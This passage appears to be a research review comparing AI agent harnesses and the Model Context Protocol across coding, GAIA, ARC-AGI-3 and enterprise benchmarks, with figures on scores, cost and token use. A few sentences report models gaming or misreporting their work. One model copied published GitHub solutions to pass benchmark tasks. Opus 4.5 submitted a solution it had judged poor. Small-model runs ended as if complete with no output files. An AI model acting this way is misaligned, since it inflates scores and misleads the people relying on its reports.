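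In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained a larger gain from a simpler starting point. Their first harness had only one tool, a shell, and scored 69.7% on Terminal-Bench 2 with GPT-5.4. In each round, an agent studied the failures, edited the harness and predicted which tasks each edit would fix or break. The next round tested those predictions, and the system undid edits that had not worked. After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the best version scored 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's Codex harness.

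Lin and colleagues then put the new parts into the original harness one at a time. Long-term memory, which held 12 lessons from earlier runs, raised the score by 5.6 points. A more elaborate shell tool added 3.3 points, and code that forced a final check added 2.2. The new system prompt, with 79 lines of general working rules, lowered the score by 2.3 points. The agent predicted about half of the tasks that its edits would fix, but only 11% of those they would break.

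### Fitting the benchmark

Both Terminal-Bench results come from searches that used the same 89 tasks to improve the harness and to produce its final score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the exercise as a discovery problem. They checked the harnesses for task-specific text, but a harness can fit a benchmark without naming any of its tasks. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten versions also favors lucky runs. The rise from 69.7% to 77.0% amounts to six or seven tasks.

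When Lin and colleagues moved their finished harness to SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more issues out of 500. It used 12% fewer tokens, so on these tasks the harness mainly saved money. On Terminal-Bench 2, it added 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 6.3 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 5.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Because the harness was developed on the Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, these gains are evidence that it carries over to other models, but they provide little evidence about other tasks.

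Wang and colleagues tested a version of the same method with five rounds instead of ten. With access to the benchmark's tests, it raised the average score of three models from 67.6% to 69.7%, far below the 82.0% from five attempts per task. Without the tests, it did slightly worse than the starting harness. The comparison is a little unfair to harness search, because a good harness can be reused while extra attempts cost money on every task. But they also found little improvement on tasks they had kept out of the search. The exception was ARC-AGI-3, a set of long, unfamiliar interactive games, where adapting the harness to each game did 80% better than repeated attempts with a fixed harness and a similar budget.

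Other experiments found gains on unseen tasks. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, had five leading models improve harnesses and scored the results on tasks that the models could not access. They measured the share of the possible improvement that each model achieved:

g = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

For example, a g of 0.29 would raise a harness's score from 50% to 64.5%. The highest average g was 0.63, on OfficeQA, while the averages on Terminal-Bench ranged from 0.01 to 0.29. The starting harnesses were deliberately basic, so these gains show that automatic improvement works, but not that it surpasses the best existing harnesses. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports that a harness tuned with Opus 4.6 still added 5.6 points on an agent benchmark when Haiku 4.5 replaced Opus 4.6.

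Even on unseen tasks, a higher score may reflect greater reliability rather than new abilities. Kim and colleagues separated the two by running each task many times. On LawBench, a test of predicting criminal charges, an optimized harness scored 25 points higher than the original with one attempt per task, but only 3 points higher with 64. It solved seven tasks that the original never solved and failed four that the original did solve. On the hardest tasks in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, a gain remained even with 128 attempts per task. The share of tasks solved at least once rose from 83% to between 89% and 92%.

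Kim and colleagues also tested the classification harness on three new datasets, and with 64 attempts it did worse than the original on all three. They traced one of these results to the harness's code, which chose instructions partly by counting the possible labels. For datasets with many short labels, it allowed several answers separated by semicolons. This suited LawBench, where a case may involve several charges, but caused errors on a set of bank customers' questions, each of which had only one correct label.

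### Ability, cost and convenience

Retrieval, memory and reliable checks are the strongest candidates for adding ability, because they can give the model information it would otherwise lack. Context management adds ability when the history would not fit in the context window, and otherwise mostly affects cost. Tools and planning lists add ability for models that can't manage well without them, but that alone does not raise what the best agents can do. In Fan and colleagues' tests, planning raised Nemotron-3 30B to 25.2% on SWE-bench Verified at 9 cents per issue. In another setting, the 120B version solved 34.0% at 10 cents per issue without any history management.

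For stronger models, planning lists, simpler tool sets and skills that load on demand mainly save money. So do the small scripts that *Harness^2* describes, which carry out a fixed procedure so the model doesn't have to work through it token by token. Subagents built for specific tasks make the agent more capable at those tasks, while general ones may only add expense.

Approval settings, activity logs and a clear display of the agent's edits mainly make an agent easier to use and supervise. *Beyond the Model* treats permissions and logging as supporting functions and leaves them out of its component tests, and Fan and colleagues kept permission handling the same throughout, so neither experiment measured whether these features affect success. They probably affect deployment most, since a company may not let an agent work on its systems unless it can limit and review what the agent does.

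## How much complete harnesses add, and whether stronger models need them

Most people who use agents choose a complete harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, and never test its parts separately. Estimates of how much this choice changes a model's score range from no measurable effect to nearly 48 percentage points. The studies compared different things, so most of these estimates can be right at once.

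### Large differences

On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is almost twice the 4.9-point range among the six leading models in SEAL, which scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. Zhang and colleagues took these figures from software vendor Morph's leaderboard. They acknowledge that public comparisons like this can't show which part of a harness made the difference, because different teams built the harnesses with different budgets.

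The gaps are wider on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests models in more than one harness. On a small set of software issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in SWE-agent, a harness for software work, but only 34% in HAL's general-purpose harness. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12% respectively, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points. Gundlach and colleagues explain that in the general-purpose harness, the model has to write Python code for every action, even a web search.

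Gundlach and colleagues used HAL's results for 18 models to ask whether scores depend more on the model or on the harness. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which together accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding which harness was used improved the prediction more than adding which model was used.

The result depends on holding cost constant. When an expensive model scores higher than a cheap one, the analysis counts the part of the gap associated with price as an effect of cost, not of the model. Someone who can pay for the best model might therefore still gain more from changing models than from changing harnesses. Most of the harnesses also appeared on only one benchmark, and Gundlach and colleagues caution that some may fit that benchmark too closely to work well elsewhere.

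Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted 139 questions three times each in three harnesses:

- ReAct, the basic agent loop.
- A harness with separate roles for planning, acting and rating progress.
- A harness in which the model writes a complete plan before it starts to use tools.

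Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly in ReAct and 84% in the harness with separate roles. GPT-5.5's best and worst scores on the same questions were only 6 points apart.

The 28-point gap for Opus probably overstates what the extra structure added. It leaves out runs that failed because of an error in Anthropic's service, and counting those runs as wrong halves the gap to 14 points. The ReAct harness also had no text editor, and it had an interactive web browser instead of web search. The other two harnesses shared one set of tools and, in Starace's statistical analysis, helped Opus by nearly the same amount, so the tools may explain much of the difference. Starace also ran every model with its extended reasoning turned off, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than usual.

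### Small differences

METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own general-purpose harnesses by measuring the length of the tasks a model could complete with each. It tested Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 with Codex and Triframe, a harness in which several subagents propose each action and others rate the proposals. Preliminary tests suggested that Opus did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so both products were compared with strong baselines.

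METR then bootstrapped the results, recalculating them on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. Codex came out ahead in 14.5%, which leans toward Triframe but is not statistically significant. A shortage of tokens doesn't seem to explain Claude Code's result, since raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed it.

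Some of the failures came from METR running Claude Code and Codex without a user, whereas developers mostly work with them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who was not there. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could make the products perform moderately better.

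*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) also found small differences in scores between harnesses. It tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the other two. Each task counts for 2 percentage points, and only MiniMax's 8-point gap came close to statistical significance.

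The differences in token use were much larger. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, even though the two took similar numbers of turns. Some of this gap probably arises because the harnesses count tokens differently. Goose's reported total for Qwen is roughly 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. A harness that resends the session history on every turn would normally use far more than 750. Vats and Golev consider the 40-fold ratio robust, but they name token accounting as one likely cause. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, which report the same kinds of tokens, differed by less than a factor of two.

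*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro, reports the largest of these experiments. The team ran three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on all 642 tasks in three harnesses. The minimal harness, mini-swe-agent, provides a shell, and the other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

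| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Dan and colleagues calculated that the choice of task accounted for 31.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between runs.

These percentages make both the model and the harness look less important than they are. If one harness succeeded in 90% of attempts and another in 95%, the second would fail half as often, but the difference between them would account for less than 1% of the variance in individual outcomes, because most attempts succeed with either. The differences in the table are more useful for choosing a harness. They are under 2 points for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and 7.5 points for Inkling.

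### Why the estimates disagree

The quality of the baseline explains much of the conflict. On ProgramBench, the test of writing a whole program from scratch, *Beyond the Model* reports that Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.88 in the minimal mini-SWE-agent, 51.68 in OpenCode and 52.33 in Claude Code. Claude Code's gain is therefore more than 9 points over the minimal harness but less than 1 over OpenCode. Gundlach and colleagues, who measured most harnesses against HAL's general-purpose one, similarly note that many would have looked far better against a baseline that allowed no tool calls.

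A simple harness can still work well. Opus 4.5 did as well in METR's ReAct, a plain loop, as in Claude Code. Opus 4.7 did badly on GAIA in the same kind of loop, but the loop also had different tools there.

The measured effect of harnesses relative to models reflects which harnesses and models an experiment includes at least as much as it reflects agents in general. Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses and found that the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as the model. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, the model produced about nine times as much variance as the harness. Zhang and colleagues had picked models with similar scores and designed harnesses that differed sharply in how they handled memory and errors. Dan and colleagues used three working harnesses and included Inkling, which was clearly weaker than the other two models. Without Inkling, the average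 scores of the two remaining models differ by less than a point, and so do the averages of the three harnesses.

Scores near 100% also leave little room for a harness to help. Dan and colleagues marked 51 of their tasks as hard because several models had failed them. Inkling solved 21 of these (41%) in Pi and 32 (63%) in OpenCode, a gap almost three times as wide as on the full set. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every harness, so difficulty alone doesn't make the harness important.

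Limits on steps and memory have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues stopped each run after 50 steps, which gives an advantage to a harness that prevents wasted effort. METR gave its agents at least 8 million tokens per run, and Dan and colleagues gave theirs a context window of a million tokens. With so much room, a harness that manages memory well adds less.

A harness can suit one model better than another. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 98 scientific tasks, such as cleaning experimental data and deciding which conclusions it supports. It ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex, two harnesses made by other developers. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14.1 points higher in Claude Code, and Kimi K3 6.6 points higher. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15.5 points higher in Codex, and Seed2.1 Pro 5.6 points higher. Averaged over the four models, the two harnesses scored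 almost the same.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a company can gain an advantage by developing a model and its harness together. Anthropic, for example, can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude's behavior. In HAL's data, Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, though Gundlach and colleagues say they can't show that joint development was the cause. METR found that Opus 4.5 gained nothing measurable from the harness its developer had tuned for it, which is evidence that the advantage is not universal.

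A harness can also raise a score without helping the model solve anything. While repairing SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. If two harnesses give different access to the web, part of the difference in their scores may come from looking up answers. The Opus 4.5 scores of 45.9% and 55.4% come from the benchmark before these repairs.

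Competent harnesses differ most consistently in how many tokens they use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, though its scores were only 1.5 points apart. But the size of the gap depends on the model. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million tokens per solved task in all three harnesses.

### Whether stronger models gain less

If harnesses help stronger models less, the advantage they provide today is temporary. *Beyond the Model* provides the most direct evidence on this. It tested ten Qwen and DeepSeek models of different strengths, each in both mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode.

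On a sample of 300 issues from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage shrank from 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 for the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped the oldest, DeepSeek-R1, helped the mid-range models more, and added only 0.6 points for the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A weak model may be unable to use a complicated harness, while a strong one can often repair an issue without it. The best DeepSeek model solved only about a third of the issues in either harness, so the gap didn't narrow for lack of room to improve.

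Public results for Claude models show the same decline. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 13.6 points higher with the OpenHands harness than with mini-SWE-agent, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 5.5 points higher.

The pattern reversed on longer and less predictable work. On 70 ProgramBench tasks, only the newest models in each family consistently did better in OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, where agents use existing code repositories to reach practical goals, OpenCode began to help at Qwen3.6-Max in one family and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the other, and weaker models did not gain. GitTaskBench has only 54 tasks, so the exact turning points are uncertain.

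*Beyond the Model* offers two explanations for the contrast. Repairing an issue follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes a few functions, whereas ProgramBench can require tens of thousands of lines of code. Developers may also have trained recent models specifically on issue repair, because the industry has focused so heavily on it. If so, the models have learned the routine that the harness used to supply, and the decline on SWE-bench is weak evidence about tasks that developers have not yet trained for.

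Starace's results fit this account. On GAIA's easier questions, the gap between the best and worst harness fell from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps for the same models were 26, 22 and 28 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but this did not hold on the harder questions. Because ReAct's tools were different, it is still hard to say what the models were gaining from.

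In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (November 2026), Wang and Huang tested five harnesses on 18 tasks, using small models that run on a home computer, from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. Their own harness, Mingbird, had the highest average score at every model size, with a lead ranging from 0.075 to 0.819 on a scale from 0 to 1. They could not tell whether the effect of the harness grows or shrinks as models get larger.

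Their reasons apply to other studies too. A harness that fails with every small model stays near zero while the others improve, so the spread between harnesses seems to grow with model size. With the larger models, the leading harnesses already had perfect scores on 8 of the 18 tasks, which makes the spread seem to shrink. One of the four models came from a different family and produced a peak in the middle. Depending on which results they include, researchers could find a rise, a decline or a peak in the same data.

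For these small models, the choice of harness often determined whether a run produced anything to grade. Of 357 usable runs, 127 produced none of the required files, and 85 of those 127 ended normally, as if the work were complete. The share of runs with none of the required files was 6% for Mingbird and 69% for mini-swe-agent. Most of Mingbird's advantage did not come from the six checks it runs before accepting that a task is finished, although Wang and Huang had designed it around them. Turning off all six made no statistically clear difference to the average score at any model size, but removing a rule that stops the model from repeating an action lowered the smallest model's score by 0.411.

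Zhang and colleagues argue that a better model cannot replace a harness's feedback, and they point out that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models have improved, instead of removing them. This is weak evidence that those parts still add to what the models can do, because companies also add features to make a product cheaper or easier to supervise. Gundlach and colleagues consider whether future models will build whatever tools they need as they work. They think harnesses are more likely to stay important or become more so, but they describe this as a personal view, and their data cover too short a period to test it.

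### Memory on ARC-AGI-3

One of the largest recent harness effects involves some of the strongest models available. In ARC-AGI-3's games, an agent gets no instructions and must work out the rules by playing. The score reflects how many actions the agent needs compared with people.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of dropping them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used about a sixth as many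 output tokens.

ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, replied that its official scores use one standard setup without company-specific features so that comparisons are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes long sessions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the total cost of each run at six levels of reasoning effort.

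| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

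Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. With no reasoning effort, it presumably had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the adapter's handling of the session history must matter too. The adapter also lowered the cost at every effort level.

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That run used the adapter. In the standard harness, it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

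The difference of almost 30 points shows that even a very strong model needs a harness that preserves what it has learned, but not that it needs an elaborate one, since the adapter supplies no plan and no tools for particular games. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and runs them the same way in ChatGPT and Codex, so the standard harness withholds something the model normally has. ARC Prize withholds it to find out what each model can do through the same minimal interface.

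The model still matters a great deal. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% to the harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games with similar memory features. In ARC Prize's own harness, the official score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra, a larger gain than the adapter then added.

Across the two Astra models, the gap between the two setups fell from 37 points to 30. This also doesn't show that the harness is becoming less important, because the score with the adapter cannot exceed 100%. Once it reaches that limit, any improvement in the standard harness's score narrows the gap.

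Systems built for the benchmark can also do well with much less computing power. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Competition entries run under strict computing limits (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*). Faisal attributes some of this progress to systems that adapt during the test, so the winning score doesn't measure what a harness adds on its own.

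### Applying the four tests to harnesses

A better harness can clearly raise the score of the same model. The largest gains come from replacing a harness that loses information or doesn't suit the model. Two competent harnesses often differ by only a few points, which an experiment with 50 or 100 tasks can't measure reliably.

Most of these gains still left the model's score below that of the best existing system. In *SciWorkBench*, Claude Code raised GLM-5.3-Flash's score by 14 points to 47.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Opus 5 in Claude Code both scored slightly above 57. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the tasks with only a shell, close to the 99.4% that Opus 5 solved in Claude Code. ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest exception, because Astra's score with the adapter was the highest any system had achieved.

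Whether a harness keeps helping as models improve depends on what it provides. Preserving memory still added almost 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, down from 37 for its predecessor. Extra structure for repairing software issues helps much less than it did with earlier models. On whole programs and other open-ended work, the newest models gain more from a complex harness than older ones did.

The remaining question is whether the same abilities would have arrived as soon without a particular harness. On ARC-AGI-3, they had already arrived, because OpenAI was using both memory features in its own products when it tried them on the games. Adding them to the test therefore corrected the measurement without bringing the ability forward. For Claude Code, the best evidence is METR's earlier trials. In April 2025, two months after the product's release, METR tried it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and saw no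 major improvement over its own harnesses. It later got the same result with Claude Opus 4.

Harnesses in general have therefore raised what agents can do, since a model without tools, memory or feedback can't complete long tasks. But the basic loop is now easy to build, and complete products such as Claude Code have added little to the best scores on the most studied tasks. They mainly speed deployment by making existing abilities cheaper and easier to use. This conclusion is most certain for repairing software issues and for METR's tasks, and least certain for writing whole programs, where OpenCode and Claude Code added 7 to 9 points over a minimal harness. Those experiments used only Qwen and DeepSeek models, so they don't show whether a complex harness would also raise the best score any system can reach.

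## What the Model Context Protocol changes

MCP lets a model's tools reach more outside systems and saves developers a lot of work in connecting them, whereas a better harness changes what the model does with its tools. Whether agents also succeed more often with MCP depends on which tools a server offers and what the agent could use before.

### One exchange, step by step

When an assistant uses MCP to look for a free hour in an office calendar, its application exchanges messages with servers through code called an MCP client.

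1. The client contacts the calendar server and finds out which features it supports.
2. The client requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description and the format of its inputs.
3. The harness adds these descriptions to the model's context, next to those of its built-in tools.
4. When the model calls a calendar tool, the client sends the call to the server, which looks up the appointments and returns them.
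5. The harness adds the appointments to the context, and the loop continues as with any other tool.

The server is ordinary software that needs no language model.

Until July 2026, the first step was usually to open a session. Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) shows the messages involved. The client sent its details, the server returned a session ID, and every later request had to include that ID. If a service ran on several machines, its operators had to route each client back to the machine that had issued its ID or give all the machines a shared record of sessions.

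The revision of July 28, 2026 made the protocol stateless, meaning a server can process a request without any record of earlier ones. It removed the initial handshake and the session ID. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's details, so any machine running the server can handle it. McCaffrey (2026) explains in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* that companies can now run MCP servers with the same equipment and software as their other web services.

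Some work still requires information from earlier steps. A shopping server can return a basket number, which the model includes when it calls the server to add an item. If a server needs the user's permission to delete three files, it returns the question with an encoded record of the unfinished call. The client collects the user's answer and resends the call with the answer and the record. For long jobs, an optional extension lets the server return a task number that the client can use to check progress, even after a crash.

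The protocol's maintainers think these visible numbers often work better than hidden sessions because a model can pass them from one tool to another, but they give no measurements. Most of the revision concerns traffic, security and maintenance. For example, it makes a calendar connection cheaper to run for a million users, but doesn't change which free hour the assistant finds.

### Ten applications and 100 services

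Without a standard, developers may have to write N × M connectors to link N applications to M services. With a standard, each application needs one client and each service needs one server, for a total of N + M implementations. For 10 applications and 100 services, that means 110 implementations instead of up to 1,000 connectors.

The standard saves work when multiple applications share the same service implementations. A single application that connects to 100 services needs either 100 custom connectors or 101 implementations of the standard, so it gains nothing. Two applications that each connect to those services need either 200 custom connectors or 102 implementations.

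A shared server may also do less than a custom connector. For *Building MCP servers in the real world*, Orosz and Nilsson (2025) interviewed Jeremiah Lowin, whose company Prefect makes a popular kit for writing MCP servers. Lowin pointed out that a server can ask the user for confirmation during a tool call, but most client applications didn't support this. A company like PayPal, whose customers use many applications, would have to leave the feature out, even for money transfers.

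Coding agents are reducing the work of writing connectors. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new public MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Claude Code accounted for most of the AI-assisted servers. If an agent can write a custom connector quickly, a standard saves less initial work, but without one, someone would still have to maintain and secure 1,000 connectors instead of 110.

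On its face, this speeds up deployment. Developers could have built any of the 1,000 connections before MCP existed, and the standard lets them do it sooner and at lower cost. Giving a tenth application access to a calendar that nine others can already read doesn't raise the limit of what agents can do. Much of the use that Orosz and Nilsson describe is of this kind. According to Lowin, companies often use MCP to give employees an easier way to use systems they could already access. At the booking company GetYourGuide, an MCP server helps customer-service staff find out how many people a booking covers, information the company already had.

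The protocol can also make a company more willing to deploy agents. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) compares MCP with command-line tools on 14 points. It rates the command line higher for setup, speed and cost, and MCP higher for security, governance and scale, partly because MCP can produce a structured record of who did what. A security team may be more willing to approve an agent if it has such a record, but the record doesn't help the agent finish its task.

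### Whether MCP raises task success

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether MCP tools help, largely because they compare the tools with different alternatives. *Help or Hurdle?* (2025) gave six models access to MCP tools on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, and average accuracy fell by 9.5%. Models can attempt many such questions without tools, so the text that the tools returned could easily lower accuracy more than it raised it.

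*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) instead tested agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. With MCP tools added, most models completed more tasks in fewer steps. One tool call can replace a long series of clicks, so the alternative to MCP was much clumsier here than in the earlier experiment. Both experiments used models that are now old.

The largest recent comparison is *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026), by researchers at ServiceNow, which sells business software. It tested four models on 729 tasks across three business platforms: ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext. One kind of agent used the tools in a publicly available MCP server for each platform. Another had a terminal, in which it could write its own requests to the platform's API.

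One task was to order an iPad Pro through ServiceNow. The MCP agent found the item, but its server had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket instead and failed the task. The terminal agent made formatting mistakes and sent requests to addresses that didn't exist, but it kept trying alternatives until the order went through.

The MCP agent could not complete 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks because it lacked the necessary tools. Bechard and colleagues therefore also compared the agents on the 444 tasks across all three platforms that should have been possible with the available tools.

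| Model | MCP tools, all tasks | Terminal, all tasks | MCP tools, feasible tasks | Terminal, feasible tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% | 72.7% | 51.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 78.7% | 60.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8% | 73.5% | 59.9% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 77.5% | 56.8% | 78.3% |

Roughly half of the gap remains on the feasible tasks, and Bechard and colleagues attribute this remainder to overly rigid tools. For example, a tool for reporting an incident may accept only a handful of the dozens of fields the platform supports, so an agent can't fill in the others.

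They then replaced the whole catalog with a single general tool that could send any request to the platform's API. Without a terminal or files, Sonnet's success rate rose from 32.9% to 73.5% and Opus's from 39.2% to 79.2%, about the same as with a terminal. An MCP server could offer the same tool. Browser agents in the same experiment also received their controls from an MCP server, and they completed between 69% and 80% of all tasks. The problem was therefore the narrow tools, not the protocol. ERPNext's server has only seven tools, but they are very general, and MCP agents using them came much closer to matching terminal agents than those using ServiceNow's 83 tools.

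Ready-made tools may still help weaker models catch up. With a terminal, the small model Qwen-3.6-27B scored 23.0 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with MCP tools it scored 5.2 points below. With a prepared tool, a weak model doesn't have to find the right request itself. But part of the gap narrows because missing tools limit what any model can score.

*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) removed the differences in coverage by presenting the same set of actions either as MCP tools or as typed commands. It tested six models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. MCP did better in eight of the 18 comparisons and worse in ten. The largest difference was for Qwen3-14B, which scored 36.6 points lower with MCP on the household tasks but 4.9 points higher on shopping. Without that household result, MCP scored about half a point higher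 on average.

In some of the failures, the model had chosen a valid action but formatted the call incorrectly. Shi and colleagues added a step to the harness that keeps the chosen action fixed and asks the model only to correct the call. Gemini-2.5-Flash's MCP scores rose by 4.4 to 9.0 points.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same task on the live GitHub service. The agent had to find an issue, apply a supplied fix on a new branch, submit it for review and count the files in a folder. In five harnesses that support MCP, three of 19 runs failed with GitHub's MCP server, and three of 19 failed with command-line tools. Two minimal harnesses without MCP support completed all eight of their runs.

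The sample is small, and the counts are equal only when the smallest model is included. Without that model, there were three failures in 14 runs with MCP and one in 14 without, though the researchers chose this split after seeing the results. The evidence gives little reason to expect MCP to raise success rates where a service already has a good API or command-line program.

### The cost of tool descriptions

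Each connected tool takes up space in the context window. Most of the MCP-capable harnesses that Alier Forment and colleagues tested sent every tool description again with every request. GitHub's server added 44 descriptions. Claude Code sent 74 in total, including 27 for its own tools. Descriptions vary widely in size, and *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* estimates that MCP adds anywhere from 100 to 55,000 tokens. If the descriptions took up 10,000 tokens per call, a task with 20 model calls would use 200,000 tokens on them.

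Measured effects on total token use vary just as widely. *Help or Hurdle?* reports that MCP multiplied input tokens by 3.25 to 236.5. Alier Forment and colleagues compared MCP with the command line in 13 cases, using the same harness and model for both. MCP runs used 0.43 to 29 times as many input tokens as command-line runs, with a median of 0.93. The harness made a more consistent difference. Input tokens for a typical completed run ranged from about 15,000 to 289,000, depending on the harness.

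Model providers charge less for text they have recently processed, so resending tool descriptions costs less than the token count suggests. The descriptions still take up the same amount of space in the context window.

Tools can also interfere with each other. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes an agent that can work on the same project through a browser, a terminal and GitHub's MCP server. Switching branches in the browser doesn't switch the branch in the terminal, so the agent can lose track of which version it is editing even though each tool works properly by itself.

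Microsoft's researchers examined 1,470 MCP servers. Most had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256. The names of 775 tools clashed with those of other tools, and 32 servers had a tool called "search". One tool returned an average of 557,766 tokens, more than GPT-5 could take in at once. Many servers also failed to flag errors. GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of 5,983 results without an error flag described an error. An agent might then mistake a failed search for one that found nothing.

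Microsoft researchers cited earlier work in which large tool sets lowered some models' performance by up to 85%, though they expected newer models to do better. At the time, OpenAI recommended fewer than 20 tools, and GitHub's MCP server alone had 91.

One remedy is tool search, where the harness lets the model look up tools and adds a tool's description only when the model requests it. Of the harnesses that Alier Forment and colleagues tested, only Hermes worked this way. It sent seven descriptions instead of 44 and could still reach all of GitHub's tools. Its completed MCP runs used a median of 70,836 input tokens, compared with 216,986 in the four harnesses that sent every description. Other features of Hermes may account for some of this difference.

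Another remedy is to let the model call tools from code. An agent updating 50 records in the ordinary loop may need 50 tool calls, and every result enters the context. A short program can make all the updates and return one line listing any failures. Anthropic had added both remedies to its API by December 2025, according to its *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*.

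Using fewer, more general tools also lowers costs. In Bechard and colleagues' experiment, the single API tool cut Sonnet's average cost per task from 51 cents to 15. The July 2026 revision of MCP helps less. It lets a client keep a server's tool list for a set time, which saves requests to the server, but the model still needs the tool descriptions in its context. How much MCP costs therefore depends heavily on the harness that uses it.

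### When access makes a task possible

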